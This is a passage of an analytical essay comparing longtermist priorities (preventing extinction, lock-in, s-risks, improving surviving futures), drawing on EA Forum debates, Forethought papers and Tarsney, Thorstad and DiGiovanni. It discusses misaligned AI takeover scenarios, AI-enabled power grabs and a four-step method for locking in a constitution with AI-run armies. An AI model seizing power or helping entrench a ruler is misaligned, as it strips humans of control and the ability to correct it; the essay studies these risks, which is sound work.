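People who care about a group can also be wrong about what is good for it. Someone who thinks that any life is better than none may support factory farming for the animals' sake. Visible campaigns can create opponents too. If most Democrats became vegan, some Republicans might eat more meat to show which side they were on. The policy group could avoid some of these problems by campaigning for specific protections rather than for more concern in general. For example, a rule against creating minds that suffer would protect digital workers without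 encouraging anyone to make more of them.

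## When do these aims call for different work from preventing extinction or lock-in?

Some projects serve several aims at once, but others help with one and hinder another, which makes the donor's decision harder. When the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating extinction and the quality of the future, *jackva's quick takes* called the topic strange, because few projects differ predictably in which of the two they affect. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives examples that support this. Pausing AI development would give people time to prepare for many dangers at once, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would help outsiders find out about the largest ones.

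### Six projects and four aims

In the table, a plus means that a project probably helps with an aim, and a minus means that it probably hinders it. A question mark with either sign means that the sign is open to dispute, and a question mark alone means that neither sign looks clearly more likely to be right.

| Project | Prevent extinction | Prevent lock-in | Reduce s-risks | Raise the value of surviving futures |
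|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defence | + Fewer pandemics could kill everyone | + Fewer emergencies for rulers to exploit | ? Space settlement becomes likelier, but humanity avoids a harsh recovery | + Fewer survivors end up poor and at war |
| Refuges | + Some people live to rebuild | ? The few who rebuild may set the rules for everyone after them | −? A rebuilt civilisation can cause vast suffering, and an empty world can't | ? It depends on the survivors' values |
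| AI alignment | + Fewer AI systems would kill everyone | ? Fewer AI systems seize power, but people can use obedient ones to seize it | ? Fewer AI systems ignore suffering, but cruel rulers and near misses become likelier | +? People can pursue good aims, if they have them |
| Slowing AI | + Developers have longer to make AI safe | +? Governments have longer to prepare, but so do plotters | +? Developers race less, unless a more reckless group takes the lead | +? People have longer to reflect, with the same exception |
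| Reducing great-power conflict | + Fewer wars could end civilisation | +? Nobody conquers the world, but peace might come from a permanent world government | + Rivals cooperate more and race less | + People can agree on how to share power and space |
| Faster space settlement | +? Colonies could outlive a disaster on Earth, but might also fight | − The first settlers' values may last | −? Suffering can spread, but settlers could also relieve it | ? Settlers reach more resources before anyone knows how best to use them |

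Someone worried about s-risks should distinguish between pandemic defence and refuges, which look much alike to someone who only wants humanity to survive. Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering from a global catastrophe and later settling space, and otherwise dies out. Suppose also that, without a catastrophe, our present civilisation has a 2% chance of causing vast suffering. If a catastrophe happens, the chance of vast suffering becomes 0.9 times the risk from a rebuilt civilisation. So pandemic defence reduces s-risks if the risk from a rebuilt civilisation would be above about 2.2%, a ninth higher than ours. If the chance of recovery were only 80%, that risk would have to be above 2.5%, a quarter higher than ours.

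A refuge makes the greatest difference when everyone outside it dies. Its survivors then rebuild civilisation in a world that would otherwise have had no people, which carries some risk of vast suffering however kind they are. If we consider only s-risks, that is bad unless another species or aliens would have done worse in our place. Work on foods that people could produce after a disaster is harder to judge, because if people would have rebuilt anyway, better food may leave them less desperate, which could make them less dangerous.

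Slowing AI helps with most aims, but a partial slowdown might help people who want to seize power. Hutchinson observes that if AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan a takeover with it. If progress were very slow, governments could adapt. The danger is greatest in between, when a few people can see what is coming and make plans but governments can't keep up. Someone who mainly fears a human dictatorship should therefore want a slowdown long enough for governments to act.

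Reducing conflict between great powers probably helps with all four aims, though whether it helps or harms is disputed for one of them. In *Discussion Thread*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct comes mostly from future war. The main reservation is that peace might depend on a permanent world government, which in the earlier example did more harm than the terrorists it stopped.

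Faster space settlement divides the aims most sharply. People who expect extinction risk to fall to almost nothing one day often assume that humanity will have spread too widely for any disaster to reach everyone. A commenter on Hutchinson's post points out that the same distances would protect bad ideas and social structures. Another fears that the first missions to other galaxies will fix the values that rule there. Hutchinson suspects that later, faster probes would overtake them, though she grants that very rapid technological progress could change this. (Faster probes would help only if the people who sent them had better values.)

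### What does alignment do to s-risks?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the values or intentions of the people who design them. If it succeeds, fewer AI systems will take power from humans. That should prevent some of the suffering that indifferent AI systems would cause by using miserable workers or fighting wars. DiGiovanni adds that people who kept control could think about how to settle space without accidentally causing suffering.

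Alignment may do less to prevent extinction than it seems to. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill says humans would survive most AI takeovers. Sustaining our whole civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a slight wish among a few AI systems to keep people around would be enough. They might do so out of concern for us, to keep a promise, or to study us. If AI does disempower humanity, MacAskill puts the chance that the species lasts beyond 2100 at perhaps 80% or more. Another commenter finds the arguments for extinction compelling. MacAskill expects AI to settle space either way, so he thinks AI safety affects who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

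An aligned AI gives power to whoever controls it. Hutchinson thinks a human power grab is less likely than a misaligned AI to kill everyone, because a person who seizes the world usually has a use for other people. But it could be just as permanent. Alignment therefore reduces the risk of lock-in by making AI systems less likely to seize power, but also adds to it by giving ambitious people a more reliable tool. The two dangers can also combine, because a dictator might hand so much control to the AI that keeps him in office that a misaligned system could easily take the rest.

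DiGiovanni warns that a cruel ruler with an aligned AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. Decent people might too. Humans tend to value life and nature, so an AI with human values might fill space with living things or detailed simulations of wilderness. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have less reason to. If the designers of the AI with human values had given it a fixed definition of suffering that excluded the simplest minds, people might not notice the harm.

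Alignment could also make a near miss more likely, by bringing AI systems close enough to human values for a small error to be disastrous. Even a perfectly aligned AI is vulnerable if it shares the world with hostile AIs, because they can pressure it by threatening the people it cares about. Such threats wouldn't work on an AI that was indifferent to people.

To illustrate how these effects might balance, suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent AI would cause 10 units of suffering, an aligned one 2 and a near miss 100. Alignment research prevents 8 units of suffering each time it turns an indifferent AI into an aligned one, and adds 90 each time it turns one into a near miss. It therefore reduces suffering overall if fewer than about 8% of the systems it changes become near misses.

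The figure of 2 units applies when decent people are in charge. If one aligned AI in fifty served a ruler who caused 500 units of suffering, aligned systems would cause about 12 units on average, and alignment would increase suffering even if near misses never happened. If the ruler caused 100 units, the average would be about 4, and alignment would again reduce suffering. A donor who also cares about creating happiness could accept much worse odds, since alignment may be necessary for the best futures.

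DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks. Aaron Bergman of the red team leaned toward the opposite view, and nobody has the evidence to settle the question. It matters less to a donor than it seems, because AI companies would try to align their systems even without her donation. Her money would change how much alignment work gets done, how soon and of what kind. Some kinds, such as work on AI systems with one narrow technical task, have little to do with near misses.

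For someone who prioritizes s-risks, safeguards against near misses, cruelty and threats are a better use of resources than general alignment research. They would help even if alignment as a whole increased suffering, and in some cases where alignment fails. One proposed safeguard is to train early AI systems not to reason about distant superintelligences, which would give those superintelligences less opportunity to threaten them. Donors with different values could fund alignment and such safeguards together, improving the odds of a very good future while reducing s-risks overall.

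A similar doubt came up on the Forum in March 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, proposed a debate on whether a world in which AI goes well for humans would by default also go well for other sentient beings.

### Preventing a lock-in or improving it

Many people would welcome some lock-ins, such as a permanent, worldwide ban on torture. Someone trying to prevent lock-in has a reason to oppose the ban, because it would take a choice away from later generations, while someone trying to improve lock-in would support the ban if it were good enough.

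The wording of the ban would matter a great deal, because a ban that covered only beings with human bodies might never protect digital minds. One solution is to let later generations widen the ban but never narrow it. They could then correct the most likely mistake, which is leaving out beings who can suffer. They would be unable to remove protection from machines that feel nothing, but that mistake would probably do much less harm.

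A future without any lock-in could also go badly. Suppose two societies start with equal shares of a fixed stock of resources. One spends a little on keeping its workers content, so the ratio of its share to its rival's falls by 1% each generation. After a thousand generations, its rival has about 23,000 times as many resources. Nobody chose this result, and the kinder society can avoid it only by becoming less kind or by making an agreement that binds both sides. The agreement would have to last as long as the competition, so it would itself be a kind of lock-in.

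Trying to improve lock-in raises the question of who decides what counts as an improvement. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), an online discussion held during the Forum's debate, the philosopher Tyler John describes trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values, a view he calls cynical and oversimplified. Powerful people compete fiercely for power today, but hardly any of them are trying to control the distant future. John infers that the most neglected trajectory changes are those that shift power only later, such as a rule about who may settle other galaxies.

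Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate for the Forum, is uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure there is one. Visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Another participant replied that if this is a reason to expect a bad future, it is also a reason not to protect that future. Tremlett's worry is a good argument against locking in a complete plan for society, but a much weaker one against banning torture, which leaves people free to organise almost everything else as they like.

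### Why pessimists reject hastening extinction

In *Discussion Thread*, John Salter wrote that the far future looks bad on average on our current course, so reducing extinction risk only multiplies the harm. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked why Salter didn't then try to increase the risk. Salter replied that this would be hard without breaking many good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, added that persuading people to give up work one thinks harmful breaks no such rule.

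This is the difference between declining to fund the engineers and sabotaging them. People who think it wrong to kill an innocent person to improve the total have the same reason not to kill everyone. The world-destruction objection applies only to theories without such constraints. Sittler pointed out that hastening extinction would also go against the wishes of a great many people.

A pessimist may also be wrong about ethics or about the future, and nobody could correct her mistake after extinction. This reason is weaker by itself, since a future of vast suffering might be irreversible too. But killing everyone would certainly be a catastrophe for the people now alive, while the suffering it would supposedly prevent is speculative.

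An attempt to cause human extinction would probably fail even by the pessimist's own standard. If civilisation recovers from nine in ten global catastrophes, the usual result would be mass death followed by a poorer and more frightened society that could still settle space. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself. The attempt would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering, and governments might respond with permanent surveillance.

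Pessimists also have better options, such as working on safe bargaining between AI systems, protections for digital minds, or barriers to cruel rulers. People who hope for a long human future can support all of these.

### How opposed groups can both gain

DiGiovanni describes one group that lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, and another that lobbies for it in the hope of a great civilisation. Both waste their money to the extent that their efforts cancel out.

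Suppose the hopeful group values space settlement at +100, the worried group values it at −100, and both value staying on Earth at 0. They have equal budgets. If both lobby, or neither does, settlement has a 50% chance. If only one group lobbies, the chance moves 20 percentage points in its favour. Instead of lobbying, either group can pay for safeguards that make settlers' lives better and protect digital minds. Each group's contribution makes settlement 10 units better for the hopeful group and 20 units less bad for the worried one.

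Each cell lists the expected value for the hopeful group first and the worried group second.

| | Worried group lobbies | Worried group funds safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful group lobbies | 50, −50 | 77, −56 |
| Hopeful group funds safeguards | 33, −24 | 60, −30 |

If both groups switch from lobbying to safeguards, the hopeful group gains 10 units and the worried group gains 20. But each gains even more if it keeps lobbying while the other switches, so a promise to switch may not be enough. The groups could pay into a joint fund, publish their accounts, or switch gradually and stop if the other side cheats.

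They also need roughly equal strength. If the hopeful group had a hundred times as much money, it would lose little by ignoring the worried group. The worried group could hardly change whether settlement happened, but it might still achieve something by paying for safeguards.

Safeguards are a good basis for compromise because they can prevent suffering without preventing happiness as well. If 99% of people in some future would have excellent lives and 1% would suffer terribly, protecting the 1% would be an improvement on almost every moral view, whereas preventing that future altogether would appeal only to those who give suffering very great weight.

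### The Existential Choices debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week on the statement that, on the margin, reducing "the chance of our extinction" is better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users to place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment. According to the footnotes, "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two aims, and "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, which might include digital minds.

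Under the second footnote, it would not count as extinction if a conscious AI killed every human and went on to settle space. William Kiely thought this completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, so he ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk from AI deserves the most attention, but he disagreed with the statement because he counts nearly all work on that risk as improving the future. Two people who wanted to fund the same project could therefore vote on opposite sides.

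Tremlett considered defining extinction to include a world run by AI systems without consciousness. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then need to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on whether extinction had occurred.

Estimates of the risk varied just as much. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance this century of extinction in the footnote's sense at much less than 1%, and MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at between 1% and 5%. Colbourn thought it about 90% likely that, without a well-enforced global moratorium, a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere, and he doubted that the AI would count as life or matter morally. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the key danger, because other species may be unlikely to develop a technological culture if humans die out.

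Several people agreed with the statement because they doubted that anyone can improve the future. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. According to the Forum's page on *existential choices debate week*, people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. St Jules preferred work on the quality of the future because he sees no value in making sure, for future beings' own sake, that they exist. Derek Shiller argued that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. When another user replied that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction, Shiller clarified that he meant the radical changes that advanced AI may bring. One voter wrote only "I genuinely have no idea", which DiGiovanni called the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective.

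The organisers published the final vote as an image in *Best of*, a selection of the week's discussions. Even an exact count would be poor evidence about which work is better, because voters understood the question differently. The voters were also Forum users who chose to take part, and they voted under their own avatars, which may have discouraged unpopular answers. At least one reader wondered whether another had voted at the wrong end of the scale, and a bug temporarily made it look as if people had changed their votes when they hadn't. The comments are more useful because they show that people who all care about the long-term future can disagree about values, probabilities and what is achievable.

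Hutchinson thinks that longtermists have since shifted their focus further from extinction and towards risks such as extreme concentrations of power. As some evidence of this, MacAskill asked 16 people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 where to send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked AI-enabled power grabs first and misaligned AI second. Biological risk came fifth, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance last of nine. MacAskill warns that the sample was tiny and probably biased. The ranking may also reflect how neglected the problems are more than how large they are, since he estimates that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as preventing power grabs.

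Hutchinson gives some good reasons for the change. Alignment looked more promising to her in May 2026 than it had ten years earlier, because language models can work out what people want from brief, vague instructions. A model that can do this doesn't necessarily have the same goals, however. She also thought the American government was more hostile to AI safety laws, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than people might have expected. Other possible causes of the change would not be reasons to agree with it. For example, preventing dictatorship appeals to many people who don't care about the distant future, so campaigners have an incentive to emphasise it. Hutchinson now gives such risks somewhat higher priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the general mood.

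## Can anyone now predict what will improve the far future?

The donor wanted to know why the policy group's reforms would still make a difference in a million years. That question is harder for the policy group than for the engineers, because extinction is permanent, while later generations can repeal a good law or lose interest in a good value.

### How much does fading matter?

*Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* measures an improvement's persistence by how long civilisation takes to return to the path it would otherwise have followed. Suppose civilisation produces 1 unit of value a year and a reform raises this by 5%. If the gain lasts, it adds 50 units over a thousand years. If it instead shrinks by 1% a year, half of it is gone after 69 years and it adds only 5 units in total.

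Over a million years, the reform is worth 50,000 units if its gain lasts and still only 5 if it fades. The engineers' extra percentage point in the chance of survival would be worth 10,000, so the reform is either five times as good or a two-thousandth as good.

This model assumes that something pulls society back to where it was. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a case without that pull. Suppose a society's values drift at random, and each step is as likely to be an improvement as a decline. A reform that moves the society from +2 to +3 won't keep it at +3, but it raises the society's expected position by one step at every later date. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't make a reform's expected effect fade.

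Tarsney mostly studies projects that try to put the world into one lasting state instead of another. Such a project affects the far future only if both states would last. Extinction would last unless another species evolved to replace us or aliens arrived, but survival might not, since people saved from one catastrophe can die in the next. He combines these possibilities into a single rate, *r*, of events that would make it irrelevant whether the project succeeded.

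He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, which he considers a very cautious estimate. He assumes that survivors then settle space at a tenth of the speed of light.

| How often something cancels the project's effect | Value of the survival grant, as a multiple of the health grant |
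|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.0003 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 3.3 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 33,000 |
| Once in a million years | 47 million |

The two grants are equally good if such events happen about once every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the survival grant is better only when such events are more than about 80 million years apart.

Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for work on existential risk, because people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it later if it fails now. Going by the table, if something cancels a reform once in a thousand years and cancels the effect of preventing extinction once in 100,000 years, the reform is worth about a hundred-millionth as much as preventing extinction, other things being equal.

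But nobody knows *r*, and a small chance that it is very low can decide the comparison. Someone who gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance, and then gives *r* a 1 in 1,000 chance of being as low as one in a million, should still expect the survival grant to do at least 47 times as much good as the health grant. The same reasoning can favor the policy group's work. If the 5% gain has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, its expected value over a million years is about 500 units instead of 5.

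Tarsney worries that such arguments may depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. The policy group can avoid that worry only if its work is fairly likely to become permanent.

### What could make this century's arrangements last?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that there may soon be several ways to have lasting effects on the far future. He thinks history's constant upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

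The most detailed proposal comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that some feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. A dominant government could lock in a constitution in four steps:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. Put the AI in charge of the police and army, or build machines for both that obey the constitution.
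3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

Rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if they could inspect each other's systems. This is the strongest of the mechanisms because it directly addresses what usually weakens institutions, such as death, corruption and reinterpretation. But the first step assumes that someone has found a solution to alignment that can be relied on indefinitely. The original copy would also have to apply its constitution to situations its drafters never imagined, as James Madison would if asked about gene editing. It might do so faithfully and still reach decisions that nobody today could predict.

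An end to ageing would remove another source of change. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Long life alone would be only a weak barrier to change, since someone who lives for a million years has plenty of time to change his mind. The barrier would be much stronger if people could also edit their own beliefs, because a zealot might choose to make his faith unshakeable.

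Rulers could also design their successors, or a whole population that approves of them and needs no police. This could stop moral change even in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may also depend on new people whom nobody has trained to agree. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* thinks designing and modifying minds would make society less stable. That could easily be true if many groups were redesigning themselves in competition, but it is less likely if one group controls the technology and likes things as they are.

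Early claims in space could last even if nobody intended them to. Forethought estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies we could reach. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first can keep them, though owners could still change what they do with them. In the past, new weapons have overcome every strong defence, including castles and trenches, so the claims would be safe only if defenders kept their advantage until there was nothing important left to invent.

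A government might not need any of these technologies at the start. Suppose it can secure its power for ten years, and uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the government has about a 17% chance of lasting a million years, since that takes only 17 stages. If it instead faced a 10% chance of falling every ten years, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. So the argument depends on whether holding power makes it easier to hold power for longer. The Soviet Union lasted only 38 years after Stalin's death, but Stalin did not have AI.

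Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest points in the blog's own case that this century could matter enormously, and calls its main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". That seems fair, since the lock-in mechanisms are plausible but nobody has seen any of them work.

Lock-in can affect the calculation even if it is unlikely, because a reform only has to survive until lock-in happens. A gain of 5% that loses 1% of its size each year is still above 4% after twenty years. If lock-in then has a one in five chance of making it permanent, the gain is worth roughly 8,000 units over a million years, close to the 10,000 from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. This holds only if the people in power at lock-in keep the reform. For example, a campaign to protect digital minds would achieve nothing lasting if the winning government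 had never agreed to it.

### Could anyone steer it?

Lock-in would make this century's decisions last, but the policy group would still have to know which decisions to push for. In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) doubts that it could know this. He thinks we know the likely causes of extinction and have some ways to reduce them, even if only by not creating them ourselves. But the futures in which we survive are open-ended, and he expects that most attempts to improve them would help in some futures and do harm in others. We have no single control over the value of the future, and little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation over thousands of years.

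Research on forecasting partly supports him. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political forecasts were closer to chance at five years ahead than over shorter periods, though still better than chance. There is no large, checkable set of forecasts covering more than a century.

Nick Laing, a reader of Manheim's post, listed deliberate successes such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women and free treatment for HIV. These show that people can improve the world on purpose, but not that anyone can predict the effects a thousand years later. The campaigners mostly wanted to help people who were alive at the time.

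Tyler John suggested that we could build powerful AI agents with stable goals that we understand. Since such agents would decide what happens everywhere they could reach, we could predict the result. Manheim replied that giving AI systems well-understood goals is just the alignment problem, and that powerful agents with simple goals are almost certain to produce a terrible outcome. John's argument shows that a predictable far future is possible, but it doesn't help a donor who has to choose the goals.

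Manheim's confidence about extinction is also open to question. Nuño Sempere pointed out that the review of extinction risks Manheim relied on describes extinction as requiring events that are historically very unlikely or unprecedented, which creates deep uncertainty. Manheim answered that this passage concerns human-made dangers, which matter most. Even if so, those dangers are no less unprecedented. The engineers' real advantage is that they can test whether a lamp kills germs, while the policy group has no comparable test for a treaty about galaxies.

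In the S × F paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell accept much of this, and give several reasons why flourishing might be hard to improve:

- A single foundation or company can pay for protective equipment, bunkers or alignment research. Rights for AI systems and rules for space need laws, often international ones, so reformers have to persuade many other people.
- Some people will actively resist, such as those who profit from AI systems and don't want them to have welfare rights.
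- Some of the problems will arise only after AI has become far more capable. AI systems may then do most of the work on them, which could make today's efforts irrelevant.
- AI safety took many years to develop as a field. Newer fields may not have that long, and the paper says that the most neglected work looks better if AI with general human-level ability is at least three years away. It appeared in August 2025, so more than a year has already passed.

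The delay matters less for decisions that people will make early, such as what values to give AI systems. MacAskill and Trammell think work on later decisions can be worth doing even after a 90% discount. They also suggest starting with small versions of the big problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for other stars.

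### Does tractability vary less than scale?

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that problems differ less in tractability than in scale or neglect. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times harder, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times easier, so somebody would probably have solved it already. Most problems on which anyone can make progress should therefore be within a factor of about 100 of one another in tractability.

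The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the policy group's work helps and that the results last. Suppose doubling the resources of the group's field would solve 10% of its problem if the field has the right idea, and worsen the problem by the same amount if the idea is wrong. With a 55% chance of being right, the expected progress is only 1%. If the results also have only a 1% chance of lasting, expected progress falls to 0.01%, a thousand times less than for a typical problem. On the paper's figures for scale and neglect, work on survival could start to do more good per dollar at about that point. These chances are invented, and a fair comparison would apply similar discounts to the engineers' work.

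Some of the other replies are stronger. It is hard to be sure a problem is hopeless when hardly anyone has tried to solve it. If there is a 10% chance that the policy group's problem is as tractable as a typical one, its expected tractability is at least a tenth of the typical level. This is a good reason to fund research into the problem. But researchers can much more easily find out whether governments would sign a treaty than whether the treaty would matter in a million years.

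MacAskill and Trammell add that the field contains many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be intractable. But they could all be intractable for the same reason. If nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, work on any of these problems would fail to improve the far future.

The two of them find the history of AI safety the most persuasive reply. They were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate, but now there are dozens of organisations. Their experience shows that a field can quickly start producing useful research. But nobody has measured how much that research has reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and people don't cite the fields that never became tractable as precedents.

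### Is the case for preventing extinction any firmer?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists overestimate the value of preventing extinction, often by many orders of magnitude. He accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but questions how longtermists calculate this value.

Thorstad first challenges Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, and treats the cut as a 1 in 100 million chance of getting all of them. But to have even that chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction at about two in a million per century. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put this century's risk at 15%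 to 20%. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require later generations to keep the risk about 100,000 times lower than those estimates, which the present generation can hardly ensure.

A second mistake is to ignore other dangers. If the total risk from all causes stays at 20% a century, a civilisation saved today will last only another four or five centuries on average. Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion programme, assessed by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in 2017, that cuts the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. On one of their estimates of that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 at a total risk of 20% a century, or between $1,800 and $5,000 at 1%. By comparison, good health charities can save a year of life for around $100.

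The pessimism that makes preventing extinction seem urgent therefore also makes it less valuable, unless the risk will soon fall. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, survivors could expect about 10,000 more centuries, and preventing extinction now would again be enormously valuable. But something has to keep the risk that low. It might be distance, if people spread among the stars, or good defences and lasting institutions. Someone who expects every improvement in institutions to fade can't rely on institutions to keep the risk low.

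Thorstad also thinks longtermists expect too many future people. They often estimate the number by multiplying how long humanity could last by how many people each place could support. But most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average woman eventually has 1.66 children, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. This projection leaves out digital minds. It also extends present trends for centuries, so a donor who distrusts long-range forecasts shouldn't put much trust in it either.

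These corrections strengthen the case for health charities over all longtermist work, since better values are also worth less in a short or sparsely populated future. But they affect some kinds of longtermist work more than others. The table uses the earlier example of a civilisation that produces 1 unit of value a year.

| Change | If humanity lasts a million years | If the risk of extinction is 20% every century |
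|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of survival now | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| A 5% gain that fades by 1% a year | 5 | 4.1 |
| A 5% gain that lasts as long as humanity | 50,000 | 22 |

If humanity has a long and safe future, the percentage point that the engineers add to the chance of survival is worth 2,000 times as much as the fading reform. If the future is dangerous, the two are almost equally good, because the benefit of surviving fades too. The objection that the effects of reforms fade is therefore strongest for people who expect humanity to become very safe once it gets through this century.

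### Are we clueless about both?

The donor might also be unable to tell whether either kind of work does more good than harm, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it in a 2016 paper. Holding a door open for a stranger may change whom he meets and which children are born, but we have no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so we can ignore them. In harder cases, we have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh them. Better defences against pandemics would save lives, for example, but might also make governments more willing to allow dangerous research. Rights for digital minds could protect them or encourage people to create more of them.

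DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the problem is more fundamental, because we haven't thought of many of the possible consequences. We can't multiply an outcome's value by its probability if the outcome has never occurred to us. Intuition doesn't solve the problem, since we have no reason to think it accounts for those outcomes accurately enough. He would therefore evaluate each project with a range of values, without treating any number in the range as the best guess.

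Suppose the donor can defend two ways of accounting for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Under the first, the engineers' work is worth +30 and the policy group's +8. Under the second, they are worth −20 and −5. The engineers do better under the first and the policy group under the second, so neither project is better overall, and neither is clearly better than doing nothing. If the engineers had done better under both, she could have preferred them even though the two projects' ranges of value overlapped. DiGiovanni argues that the real comparisons impartial altruists face are like the original example, in which the ranking changes, and that these altruists should suspend judgement.

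If he is right, switching from improving the future to preventing extinction doesn't help. When Tremlett announced a competition for critiques of the argument, he asked whether both options were "bankrupt". The value of preventing human extinction also depends on how we compare with the species or aliens that might replace us. If they would do as well as us on average, Forethought thinks that preventing our extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. If they would do much better, preventing it would be harmful.

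The case for preventing an AI takeover depends even more on such comparisons, since the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future has to believe that a civilisation run by humans would be better. Forethought sees no strong reason why someone should trust that judgement but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. Human and AI civilisations may differ more than American-led and Chinese-led ones, which would make the comparison easier, but it would still require predicting which future would be better. Work against s-risks faces the same difficulty, since a research institute may know that torture is bad without knowing whether its work will make torture less common.

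Critics say the argument sets too high a standard, because we always act without knowing every possibility and can treat our best guess as a precise number when we have to choose. This works well when experience corrects our guesses, as it does for weather forecasters, but nobody gets feedback on effects a million years away. Still, the argument seems to imply that an impartial altruist would have no reason to deflect an asteroid that was about to hit Earth. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than that any premise about unknown consequences is true.

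*Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, explains that the argument doesn't make everything pointless, because we still have reasons to be honest and compassionate even if impartial altruism gives no guidance. What a donor should do also depends on where the argument goes wrong, if it does. A donor who decides that best guesses are good enough can go back to comparing estimates of S and F. One who sets aside effects nobody can foresee should give more weight to what her money will do in the next few decades. That favours the engineers, because a pandemic could kill people alive now. It also gives her some reason to fund the policy group's work against coups, but hardly any to fund its work on distant galaxies.
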